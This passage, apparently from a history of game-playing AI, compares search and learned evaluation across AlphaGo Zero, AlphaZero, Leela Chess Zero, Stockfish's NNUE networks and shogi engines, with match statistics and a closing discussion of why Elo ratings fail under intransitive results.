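DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was still surprisingly late to learn ladders, long forced sequences of captures that people learn as beginners.

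### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues trained a second, larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament at five seconds a move. They also entered a player that used the same network without search, choosing the move to which the network gave the highest probability. This player was rated 3055, while the full version with search was rated 5185.

Playing on learned intuition alone, without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using search and 176 graphics processors. It was also rated about 1,500 points above the 2015 policy network, though these ratings come from different tournaments.

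Search still added 2,130 rating points, which means the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the network with search. That gap is too large to measure directly, so the figure depends on a chain of results between players of intermediate strength. The researchers included games against people in the calculation because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high.

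In the 2015 comparison, adding search and the other components to the policy network had added 1,373 points, less than the later gain of 2,130, so better intuition hadn't made search redundant. However, the ratings don't fully separate the contributions of intuition and search. The network playing alone didn't use its value output, so some of the 2,130 points came from using that output rather than from looking far ahead. The network's own 3,055 points also came partly from search, because it had learned its moves by copying search results.

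### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, as measured in games at one second a move. The training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and the full nine-hour run produced 44 million of them.

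Stockfish still had a handwritten evaluation in 2017, when the preprint reported a 100-game match against it. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in the journal *Science*, reported a longer match. The rating leads below are calculated from the scores, and their 95% intervals assume that the games are independent.

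| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's rating lead | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
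| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The 2017 conditions were open to several objections. Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory to store positions it had already examined. It examined 70 million positions a second, or about 4.2 billion in a minute, so it had roughly a quarter of a byte for each. Its programmers had designed it to save time on easy moves for hard ones, but a fixed minute per move prevented this. It was also the previous year's version, and it played without the book of prepared openings that chess engines often use.

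DeepMind addressed most of these criticisms in the 2018 matches. Stockfish had a normal clock, the number of cores used at TCEC, and 32 GB of memory. DeepMind ran further matches against a development version from January 2018, against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final. AlphaZero won them all. Its rating lead in the main match was about half what it had been in 2017, which suggests that the first conditions had inflated the lead. But longer games also produce more draws, which shrink a rating lead.

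The role of hardware was harder to settle, for the same reason as at TCEC. The best evidence is a match that AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. A tenfold advantage in hardware speed therefore wouldn't explain the result.

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both its evaluation and its search, so the matches don't show how much each contributed. Silver and colleagues argued that the two belonged together, because a deep network sometimes misjudges a position badly and minimax can pass that error straight up the tree. Suppose a player has ten moves, all worth 0.5, and the network scores one at 0.9. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, while averaging gives 0.54. They noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had not yet been able to compete with those using faster handwritten evaluations. That changed once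 NNUE made a network fast enough for deep search.

The shogi match was a closer comparison of the two kinds of search, because AlphaZero's opponent, Elmo, also had a learned evaluation. In 2017 AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. Elmo used a much simpler evaluation with alpha-beta search and examined 35 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 40,000. Learned judgement alone can't explain AlphaZero's advantage in shogi, but the match doesn't show how much of that advantage came from its deeper network and how much from its different search.

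DeepMind ran all these matches itself and never released AlphaZero. Outsiders could test the method in chess only after volunteers built Leela Chess Zero from the published description.

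## 2018 to 2020: Leela Chess Zero and classical Stockfish play level

In January 2018, a month after DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint appeared, the Stockfish programmer Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero, a public attempt to reproduce AlphaZero. It grew out of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who also wrote the chess engine Stoofvlees. DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, but Leela Chess Zero relied on volunteers' home computers, which played the program against itself and sent the games to a central server. The server trained the network on these games and sent the new version back.

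Leela entered TCEC in April 2018 in the lowest division and lost 25 of its 28 games. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. In August it won the same division with two losses, and by February 2019 it was playing Stockfish in the superfinal.

Stockfish's evaluation was still handwritten. Programmers chose what to count, such as material, piece mobility, weak pawns and king safety. Most terms had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two as pieces left the board. Game results also had some influence, because volunteers tested each proposed change in thousands of fast games and kept it only if the program scored better.

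Stockfish's alpha-beta search was also far more selective than Deep Blue's. It searched the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, then searched a move again more deeply if the shallow search made it look good. This let it reach nominal depths of more than 30 plies.

Stockfish had examined about 60 million positions a second in its games against AlphaZero. Leela's speed depended on the size of its network, but it typically examined tens of thousands of positions a second on TCEC's graphics cards, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's speed.

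### The matches

The table gives results from the neural-network engine's side. An even score is 50 points in a superfinal and 100 in the Chess.com final.

| Match | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Points above even | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCEC 14 (2019), Leela | 9, 81, 10 | 49.5–50.5 | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| TCEC 15 (2019), Leela | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5–46.5 | +3.5 | 2.3 |
| TCEC 16 (2019), AllieStein | 5, 81, 14 | 45.5–54.5 | −4.5 | 2.2 |
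| TCEC 17 (2020), Leela | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5–47.5 | +2.5 | 2.7 |
| Chess.com 13 (2020), Leela | 19, 174, 7 | 106–94 | +6 | 2.5 |
| TCEC 18 (2020), Leela | 16, 61, 23 | 46.5–53.5 | −3.5 | 3.1 |

Two odd games decided season 14. In game 65 Leela had a won ending, with a knight and two pawns against a bishop and a pawn. According to *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019), the official report on the following season, Leela didn't find the winning ideas quickly enough, and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. TCEC stops a game early and awards the win when both engines' evaluations are far enough in one side's favour. Leela's evaluation had reached 8.92 pawns, above the previous season's threshold of 6.5, but TCEC had just raised the threshold to 10.

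In game 66, Stockfish's opening advantage had almost disappeared when the internet connection to the graphics cards failed. The rules required a restart from the opening, and Stockfish eventually won. If Leela had won game 65 and drawn game 66, it would have won the match 50.5–49.5.

Leela missed the season 16 superfinal by half a point, even though it didn't lose a game in the league that decided the finalists. It drew 33 of its 42 games, while AllieStein won 14, lost 4 and qualified instead. AllieStein went on to lose the superfinal by nine points. It combined its own version of MCTS with a network trained on games between other engines rather than on self-play, so some of what it learned came indirectly from handwritten evaluations.

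### What 100 games can show

If two engines are equally strong, each decisive game is equally likely to raise or lower an engine's score by half a point relative to an even result, and a draw leaves the difference unchanged. If the games are also independent, the standard error of the score after *n* decisive games is √*n*/2 points.

Season 15 had 21 decisive games, so the standard error was √21/2 = 2.3 points. Leela finished 3.5 points above an even score, about 1.5 standard errors. Twenty-one tosses of a fair coin would split 14–7 or more unevenly about 19% of the time. Leela won the title, but the match was weak evidence that it was the stronger engine.

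Over the four superfinals between Leela and Stockfish, Leela won 56 games, lost 52, and drew 292. It scored 202 points out of 400, two above an even score, with a standard error of 5.2. That gives Leela a lead of 3 rating points, with a 95% interval from 14 points behind to 21 ahead. Both engines changed between seasons, so this lead is an average over several versions. The swings from one season to the next were about as large as chance alone would produce between equal engines.

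With 79% of games drawn, it would take about 1,000 games to distinguish a lead of 10 rating points from none. At the season 15 superfinal's average of 4.15 hours of clock time per game, a match of that length would take nearly six months of continuous play.

The standard errors in the table ignore the fact that TCEC's games come in pairs. Counting by pairs changes the calculation for season 15. The list of decisive games in Haworth and Hernandez's report shows that Leela won nine pairs and Stockfish three, while in four more each engine won once. Those four pairs contain eight of the 21 decisive games, but none of them moved the score away from even. In 11 of the other 12, one engine gained half a point over an even result. In the last, a quiet opening called the Trompowsky, Leela won both games and gained a full point. The standard error is therefore

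√(11 × 0.5² + 1 × 1²) = √15/2 ≈ 1.9 points.

Allowing for pairing puts Leela's 3.5 points at about 1.8 standard errors, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive. Pairing matters more when the openings are sharper. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler counts seven pairs in season 17 in which White won both games. They account for 14 of the 29 decisive games, and allowing for them lowers the standard error from 2.7 to about 2.1.

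Leela's win in the 13th Chess.com championship was the best result for either engine. Doggers (2020), in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, reports that each side had 15 minutes plus 5 seconds a move in the 200-game final. Leela won 19 games and lost 7, with the rest drawn. Black won six games, and Leela was playing Black in five of them. The 106–94 score corresponds to a lead of 21 rating points, and equal engines would split the decisive games 19–7 or more unevenly about 3% of the time.

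That result is weaker evidence because it was Leela's best of six matches, and six matches between equal engines would include at least one such result about one time in six. But Leela also won the Chess.com championships just before and after this one, so it may have had a small but real advantage in Chess.com events. Chess.com used its own machines and faster games than TCEC, and either difference could have helped Leela.

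### Processors against graphics cards

In season 15, TCEC gave Stockfish a server with 44 processor cores and Leela two Nvidia graphics cards, an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 2080. In season 17, it gave Stockfish 88 cores and Leela four RTX 2080 Ti cards. Supporters of each engine could argue that the other had the better hardware.

Which engine had more hardware depends on how it is measured. At launch prices, the two Intel processors in the season 15 server cost about $8,200 and Leela's two graphics cards about $1,700, so equal spending would have given Leela nearly five times as much hardware. But the processors were rated at about 290 watts and the cards at about 465, so equal power would have taken away more than a third of what Leela had. Counting arithmetic operations doesn't settle the comparison. Graphics cards can do far more of them, but mostly by repeating the same operation on many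 numbers at once. That suits a large network, but an alpha-beta search spends its time on branching decisions and memory look-ups and couldn't use that capacity.

Running both engines on CPUs would have shifted the bias against Leela, which normally ran on graphics cards. TCEC entered a CPU version of Leela as a benchmark in the season 16 qualification league. It scored 26.5 out of 34 and came third of 18, behind two other neural-network engines, ScorpioNN and Stoofvlees. Both later reached the top division, so the CPU version was strong. But it never played Stockfish, and the result doesn't show how much strength Leela lost without graphics cards.

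According to Sadler, in season 17's top division TCEC played all the games between CPU-only engines first to save money on renting the GPU server.

The engines were so close that a hardware change worth 20 or 30 rating points to either side could have decided which one came out ahead over those 400 games. The matches show that learned evaluation with a relatively small search could equal handwritten evaluation with a search about a thousand times larger, on machines that people at the time considered roughly comparable. As with AlphaZero, we can't tell from them how much of Leela's strength came from its evaluation and how much from its search.

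### How each engine won and lost

The two engines had similar scores but played very differently. In *The TCEC15 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes Stockfish's defence as "trench warfare". Stockfish would accept a cramped, passive position and hold it for a hundred moves or more. In similar trouble, Leela gave up material to make its pieces active. Sadler's reports cover games he found interesting, so they can't be used to measure how often each pattern occurred, but they include both engines' evaluations at critical moments.

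In game 61 of season 15, the pawns on one side of the board had locked together. Stockfish, playing White, had to keep pieces there to protect a weak pawn, which left too few to defend the other side, where Black could attack. Leela's evaluation swung sharply in Black's favour about 15 moves before Stockfish's favoured Black at all. At move 32 Stockfish still rated the position exactly level, and it went on to lose. A development version of Stockfish was following the game on 176 threads, about four times as many as the version playing. It favoured White by 0.74 pawns, so the extra search hadn't corrected the misjudgement. The danger was probably too many moves away for either version's search to reach, and the handwritten evaluation didn't detect it.

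Leela's errors were often short-range. In game 81 of the same match, it missed a pawn advance that forced it to give up its queen for a knight. Haworth and Hernandez note that this wasn't the first time a neural-network engine had missed a sharp tactic during MCTS, which can explore a strong move too little if the policy network ranks it low.

A more elaborate example is game 8 of Season 18, in which Stockfish was two pieces down and played a quiet rook move instead of recapturing. A few moves later, Stockfish's evaluation was more than eight pawns in its own favour, while Leela's was roughly level. In *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler tested several alternative defences with his own engines, and White kept winning as long as Stockfish played White.

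Leela also found a deep combination in game 65 of that match, where it gave up its queen and three pawns for two lesser pieces. Straight after the exchange, Leela evaluated itself as 1.46 pawns ahead, while Stockfish put Leela only 0.19 ahead. One move later, Stockfish's estimate of Leela's advantage had jumped to 2.41. Stockfish had recognised how bad its position was only after allowing the sacrifice. Leela's judgement had led its search to a line that Stockfish's much larger search had undervalued.

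The engines also differed in how quickly they turned an advantage into a win. In seven pairs of games in season 17, White won both games, with Stockfish needing 62 moves on average and Leela 134. Sadler sums this up as "Stockfish mates and Leela grinds". Both engines started from the same positions, so the openings don't explain the difference. But they were playing against each other, so some of Leela's extra moves may be due to Stockfish's stubborn defence rather than Leela's slow play.

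Leela sometimes failed to win good positions. In games 55 and 56 of season 18, each engine gained a clear extra pawn from the same opening, but only Stockfish went on to win. In game 23, Leela ruled out its best plan by advancing a pawn, and Stockfish held the draw after 175 moves. But Leela's endgame play was improving. When TCEC replayed the drawn ending from season 14 with a later version of Leela, that version won with fewer than half as many inaccuracies.

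These differences make the result depend on the openings as well as the hardware. In season 17, Sadler thought Leela had more kinds of position in which it could cause Stockfish problems. Leela did especially well as White in the King's Indian, Benoni and French, openings that often lead to blocked centres. Stockfish was much better in the Open Sicilian, where the play is usually more tactical. More Sicilians among the 50 openings could have changed the winner.

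Stockfish's programmers released a rapid series of updates, and by season 18 it was defending the French and the King's Indian better. They then replaced much of its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network, which Stockfish used inside its deep search the next season.

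## 2018 to 2026: small neural networks inside deep search take the lead

The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came from shogi. In 2018, most strong shogi programs still judged positions much as Bonanza had, by adding up learned weights for groups of three pieces. A program could update this total quickly after each move, but each group always added the same amount, even in positions where it was useless. Neural networks don't have this limitation, and several teams had tried them. But according to *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018), only AlphaZero, which ran on special chips, had matched the best conventional programs.

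Their networks were too slow for alpha-beta search. A graphics card is efficient when it evaluates many positions together, but alpha-beta needs the score of one position before it can choose the next. Yu Nasu designed a network that could score positions one at a time on an ordinary processor. He called it NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network".

### How NNUE saves work

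Each input to the network pairs a player's own king with one other piece. The input is 1 if both stand on particular squares and 0 otherwise. In chess, for example, one input is 1 when White's king is on e1 and a white pawn is on e2. With 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each side) and 64 squares for that piece, each player has 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. Nearly all of them are 0. At the start of a game, only 30 of each player's inputs are 1, one for each piece besides the kings.

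The first layer turns these inputs into 256 sums for each player. Every input has a list of 256 weights, and the program adds together the lists for the inputs that are on. After a move, most inputs are the same as before, so the program adjusts the old sums instead of starting again. If **v** is the list of sums and **w**_j is the list of weights for input *j*, then

**v**_after = **v**_before − Σ_{switched off} **w**_j + Σ_{switched on} **w**_j.

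Suppose White moves a pawn from e2 to e4. For each player, the program subtracts the weights for a white pawn on e2 and adds those for a white pawn on e4. The Chessprogramming wiki shows that Stockfish's first NNUE had 256 sums per player, like Nasu's, so we can count the work for a chess position with all 30 pieces on the board:

| Task | Operations in the first layer |
|---|---|
| Multiply every input by its weights, for both players | 40,960 × 256 × 2 ≈ 21 million |
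| Add only the weights of inputs that are on | 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 |
| Adjust the old sums after a quiet move | 2 × 256 × 2 = 1,024 |
| Adjust the old sums after a capture | 3 × 256 × 2 = 1,536 |
| Recompute one player's sums after its king moves | 30 × 256 = 7,680 |

A quiet move therefore takes one-fifteenth of the work of recomputing the sums from scratch. King moves take more work because every input for that player includes the king's square.

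The program then clips each sum, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping lets a piece matter in one position and not in another. Suppose a knight adds 0.3 to a sum. If the other pieces bring that sum to −0.5, the knight raises it to −0.2, which is still clipped to 0, so the knight doesn't change the result. If the other pieces bring it to 0.2, the knight raises the result to 0.5.

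Three more layers reduce the 512 clipped numbers to 32, then to another 32, and finally to a single score. These layers must be computed in full for every position, which takes 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications, slightly more than TD-Gammon's whole network needed. Nasu sped them up by using 8-bit integers. A 2018 processor could multiply 32 pairs of these in one instruction, so the 17,440 multiplications take about 545 instructions. The first layer uses 16-bit integers, which the processor handles 16 at a time. Adjusting the layer's old sums after a quiet move takes 64 instructions, while recomputing them would take 960, so by this rough count the adjustment cuts the total from about 1,500 instructions to about 600.

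The first layer of Nasu's shogi network held 32 million weights, more than 99.9% of the total. Updating the network after a typical move uses only a small fraction of them, so it can store detailed information about where pieces belong for each position of the king and still run fast. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that his program would examine about as many positions per second as with the old kind of evaluation.

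### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Motohiro Isozaki worked with Nasu to add NNUE to YaneuraOu, Isozaki's open-source shogi program. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says that computer chess programmers largely failed to notice this work, and that it was unclear whether NNUE would work in chess. NNUE reached Stockfish in 2020.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from millions of positions that the program had scored by searching to moderate depth. Those searches used the handwritten evaluation, so the network learned to predict in one pass the score that a search using human-written rules would produce. *Chess AI* (2021) describes it as a "search depth multiplier" for this reason. AlphaGo Zero had also trained its network on search results, but it started without any handwritten evaluation.

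Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that it was about 130 rating points stronger than version 11 and typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. On Doggers's computer, it found the winning move in a chess problem that is hard for engines in 38 seconds, while the old version took almost five minutes.

This is the best comparison of learned and handwritten evaluation so far, because both versions used alpha-beta search on the same kind of processor. Stockfish's programmers had made other improvements since version 11, but Doggers attributes most of the gain to the network. According to *Chess AI*, NNUE was about half as fast as the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish therefore became much stronger while examining fewer positions.

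A gain over an older version of the same program doesn't carry over fully to other opponents. Stockfish scored 53.5 out of 100 against Leela in season 18 of TCEC, just before the change, and 54.5 in season 19, just after it. A further 130 rating points would have raised its score to about 71. Chance can't explain a shortfall that large, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about four points. The season 18 version was already stronger than Stockfish 11, which explains part of the shortfall. Leela had also improved, and the superfinal's long games produce more draws than the fast games Stockfish's programmers use for testing.

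Komodo, another leading engine, had a handwritten evaluation in season 19 and came close to relegation from the top league. Its programmers then added NNUE and renamed it KomodoDragon, and it finished third in season 20. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* notes that every engine in the top league now used a neural network, and that half of them used NNUE. It also warns that engines could lose their identity if they came to differ only in their training data.

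### Leela's judgement in Stockfish's network

Stockfish 12 could still use its handwritten evaluation. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed it completely, according to the release notes. That version also added a second, smaller network to quickly evaluate positions where one side was clearly winning, and gained up to 27 rating points over its predecessor.

Version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 more points. Its network received new inputs that showed which pieces were under threat. Handwritten evaluations had counted threats for decades, but now people chose only the inputs, and training set the weights. Version 18 also corrected its evaluations during a game, using patterns it found in its own search. Version 19 followed in September 2026 and gained up to 44 points. It dropped redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and removed the smaller network, which had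 misjudged some positions.

The source of the training scores had also changed. Stockfish's release notes for version 18 mention more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. For version 19, a strong Leela network rescored all the training positions, hundreds of billions of them, according to Stockfish's announcement.

Leela's network is far too slow to use inside Stockfish's search, but it has to score each training position only once. At 50,000 positions a second, a speed within the range of Leela's play at TCEC, one machine would take about 23 days to score 100 billion positions. Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful computers, so it could search the same number in about 200 seconds. During a game, Stockfish uses a compressed version of Leela's evaluation that takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

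Leela's network had learned from self-play in which MCTS improved on the network's first guesses. Some of what Stockfish's network can now judge in one pass therefore comes from Leela's earlier searches.

### The superfinals since season 19

Chessdom lists the results of every superfinal Stockfish has won. The table gives those since Stockfish adopted NNUE, with rating leads calculated from the scores.

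| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws, losses | Score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (2020) | Leela | 18, 73, 9 | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14, 78, 8 | 53–47 | 21 |
| 21 (2021) | Leela | 19, 74, 7 | 56–44 | 42 |
| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28, 63, 9 | 59.5–40.5 | 67 |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27, 63, 10 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 24 (2023) | Leela | 20, 64, 16 | 52–48 | 14 |
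| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 26 (2024) | Leela | 31, 52, 17 | 57–43 | 49 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

Over the nine matches with Leela, Stockfish won 227 games, drew 544 and lost 129. Its score of 499 points out of 900 gives it a lead of 38 rating points, with a 95% interval from 24 to 52 if the games are independent. In their four superfinals before NNUE, Leela was 3 rating points ahead, with an interval that included zero. The engines had been about equal, and Stockfish then became clearly stronger under TCEC's conditions.

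Single matches are much weaker evidence. My TCEC Experience (2024), a blog that follows the tournament, observed that Leela seemed to close the gap for two seasons before Stockfish dominated season 26. But if Stockfish's true lead had been 38 points throughout, chance alone would have produced swings about as large as those in the table. Stockfish also won a similar share of decisive games in seasons 19 to 21 (68%) and seasons 26 to 28 (65%), even though sharper openings had greatly reduced the number of draws.

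Some of these matches look less close when counted by game pairs. In season 26, Leela won 17 games, but over a stretch of about 35 game pairs it won only one pair while Stockfish won 14.

### What else could explain the lead

The openings may account for some of Stockfish's advantage. Sadler reports in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the score was level as late as game 51, and that Stockfish pulled ahead as the openings became more unbalanced because it won more of its superior positions. Season 20 followed the same pattern. Jeroen Noomen had arranged its openings in order of increasing bias, and the match was level after 70 games. Stockfish then won six games without a loss between games 71 and 89.

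The two engines can still be very close without set openings. Uski's forum post *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* reports a TCEC blitz match that Leela won 50.5–49.5, helped by a game that Stockfish lost on time in a winning position. But balanced openings, like those behind the CCRL ratings, tend to hide real differences.

Hardware is less likely to explain the change in 2020. Stockfish had 88 processor cores in both season 17 and season 20, and Leela had four graphics cards in both, though the models differed. Later upgrades make the full run of matches harder to compare, but a very large increase in Leela's graphics power in 2025 didn't noticeably reduce Stockfish's lead.

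Leela was improving too, so Stockfish's lead understates how much Stockfish improved after 2020. Leela's programmers moved from a convolutional network like AlphaZero's to a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Leela Chess Zero lists a network called BT4 for season 26, and Leela used versions of it in the next two superfinals. Stockfish's lead also depends on how much work went into each engine, and Stockfish had a large group of contributors.

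NNUE didn't immediately remove Leela's advantages in judgement. In game 9 of season 19, for example, Leela gave up two pieces for an attack and evaluated the position as almost level. Stockfish, playing Black, evaluated it as more than 1.5 pawns in its own favour. A few moves later, Stockfish's evaluation came to agree with Leela's, and the game ended in a draw.

Stockfish was still dangerous in long tactical sequences. In game 60, after 142 moves of slow manoeuvring, it offered a pawn, and Leela took it with a rook that had been guarding the back rank. Seven moves later Stockfish gave up its queen to break through on the other side of the board. Leela could have defended if the rook had stayed where it was.

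The engines' evaluations seem to have grown closer since then. They still differed dramatically in several games in season 20, but My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that such differences had become rare by season 27. This would be expected if Stockfish's network was learning from Leela's scores, although both engines could also have moved towards the correct evaluation independently.

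### Reckless replaces Leela

Leela nearly missed the season 28 superfinal. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reports that Leela qualified ahead of a newcomer, Integral, by beating it in the last game of the league. In season 29, Leela finished third with 31 points out of 56, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34.

Reckless is an engine by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* says that the Reckless team first applied to TCEC in August 2024 and that the engine came 22nd in its first tournament there. Less than a year later it was in the superfinal. Reckless has the same basic design as Stockfish, with alpha-beta search and an NNUE evaluation, and it runs on ordinary processors. The season 29 superfinal was therefore a match between two versions of one approach,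 so Stockfish's 59–41 win isn't evidence of how that approach compares with Leela's.

Reckless scored 41 points against Stockfish, fewer than Leela had scored in any of its previous six superfinals, as Blass (2026) points out in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the season 29 league, according to the same thread, but they played only eight games there. Reckless qualified for the superfinal by beating the weaker engines more often than Leela did, winning ten of its 14 game pairs against Integral, Obsidian and Berserk.

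Stockfish also finished ahead of Reckless on much weaker hardware. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Kovaci ran a blitz tournament from the superfinal's openings, giving each engine one thread of an old desktop processor. After 276 games each against a field of engines, Stockfish 18 had scored 65% and the best version of Reckless 55%. That version was older than the one in the superfinal.

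Season 30 began in autumn 2026. Stockfish won its Swiss tournament, ahead of PlentyChess, another NNUE engine. In November, Stockfish beat Leela in the final of the Cup, a knockout event, by five wins to four with 15 draws. Leela used a newer network called BT6. TCEC holds its leagues and superfinal after these events, and the superfinal had not started by early December 2026.

### Fast search or a large network

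These results can be interpreted as a win for search. Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela and beats it. In season 29, all eight engines in the top league except Leela combined alpha-beta search with a small network. Stockfish's network probably judges individual positions less accurately than Leela's, because a small network trained to copy a large one usually loses some accuracy. If so, Stockfish's advantage must come from its search.

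Stockfish could examine about twice as many positions with its handwritten evaluation as with NNUE, but it still played much worse. Every engine in the season 29 top league had a learned evaluation. Their designs still differ in how much time they spend judging each position, and so in how many positions they examine. DeepMind had faced the same choice with AlphaGo, where a larger policy network was too slow to help the search.

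The evidence that learned judgement beats handwritten judgement is stronger than the evidence that deep search beats a large network. Stockfish 12 replaced the evaluation and left most of the program unchanged. Matches between Stockfish and Leela still don't separate the effects of evaluation, search and hardware. A fairer test of search would compare two engines with the same network and processor, one using alpha-beta and the other MCTS.

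The result is also hard to treat as a defeat for large networks, because Stockfish, the winner, was trained partly on scores from Leela's large network. Large networks are at present too slow to win TCEC themselves. If Leela's programmers had stopped in 2020, Stockfish would have needed another source of training scores and might have been weaker.

### Shogi has kept both designs

Small networks have not taken over shogi so completely. YaneuraOu won the world championship in 2019 with an NNUE evaluation, and another NNUE program, Suisho, won the online event that replaced it in 2020. A program called dlshogi won in 2022 and 2023. Like Leela, it combines a deep network with MCTS and runs on graphics cards.

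The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* reports that Hisui, by Yuhei Omori, won the 2026 championship only on a tiebreak, which compared the total wins of the opponents each program had beaten. AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), which spells the winner's name "Hyocho", reports that dlshogi came third.

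The rules of shogi may help large networks. A shogi position has about 80 legal moves on average, compared with 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta by about 8.9 (√80) in shogi and 5.9 (√35) in chess. A faster program therefore gains less depth in shogi. Evaluation also matters more in shogi if Hoki and Kaneko were right about the effect of returning captured pieces to the board.

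These championships are weaker evidence than TCEC's superfinals because they have few games and teams bring their own hardware. A tiebreak or a more powerful computer can decide a title. But dlshogi's two titles, and another high finish in 2026, make it unlikely that a small network with a fast search is always the best combination.

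## 2018 to 2026: what ratings miss when engines beat each other in circles

An Elo list can be wrong about every match between the engines on it, however many games they play. Suppose engine A beats B 70–30, B beats C 70–30, and C beats A 70–30. Each engine has scored 100 points out of 200, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50–50 in every match. A 70–30 score normally means a lead of 147 rating points. To fit these results, A would have to be rated 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A, which is impossible.

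Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for Elo to work. They convert each expected score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which measures a rating lead on a different scale. Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results only if, for any three players *i*, *j* and *k*,

ln(p_ij / p_ji) + ln(p_jk / p_kj) + ln(p_ki / p_ik) = 0.

A score of 70% has log-odds of 0.847, so here the sum is 2.54.

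The ratings also move if a tester adds a copy of one engine. Suppose C1 and C2 are identical and score 50–50 against each other, and every pair plays 100 games:

| | v A | v B | v C1 | v C2 | Total | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70 | 30 | 30 | 130 | −35 |
| B | 30 | – | 70 | 70 | 170 | +35 |
| C1 | 70 | 30 | – | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| C2 | 70 | 30 | 50 | – | 150 | 0 |

B is now 70 points above A, so Elo predicts that B will score 60 out of 100 against A, but B actually scores 30. With ten copies of C, B's lead over A grows to 218 points, though no engine has changed. Real rating lists contain many near-copies because they often include several versions of one engine.

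Leaving out matches has a similar effect. If A and C never meet, Elo puts A first, 294 points above C, even though C would beat A 70–30. If A and B never meet, B is first, and if B and C never meet, C is. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses this kind of example to prove that, in games without draws, each schedule has exactly one set of final Elo ratings, but if no ratings fit the results exactly, some other schedule would give different ones.

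### What testers do about it

Many engine programmers test every new version against the same fixed pool of opponents, so changes in the schedule can't affect its rating. But the rating still depends on which engines are in the pool. If B usually beats C, a pool with several engines like C will favour B.

Testers also fit all the ratings together, whereas chess federations update them after each game. The best-known programs for this are Rémi Coulom's BayesElo and Miguel Ballicora's Ordo. BayesElo also estimates the advantage of playing White and the tendency to draw, and adds a few imaginary draws to prevent extreme ratings for engines with very few games. Joint fitting removes the effect of game order, but it doesn't remove cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitting plain Elo ratings makes each engine's predicted total score equal its actual total, and many different sets of results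 have the same totals. The ratings in the table above are a joint fit of this kind. Game pairs don't remove cycles either, because A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A even from fair openings.

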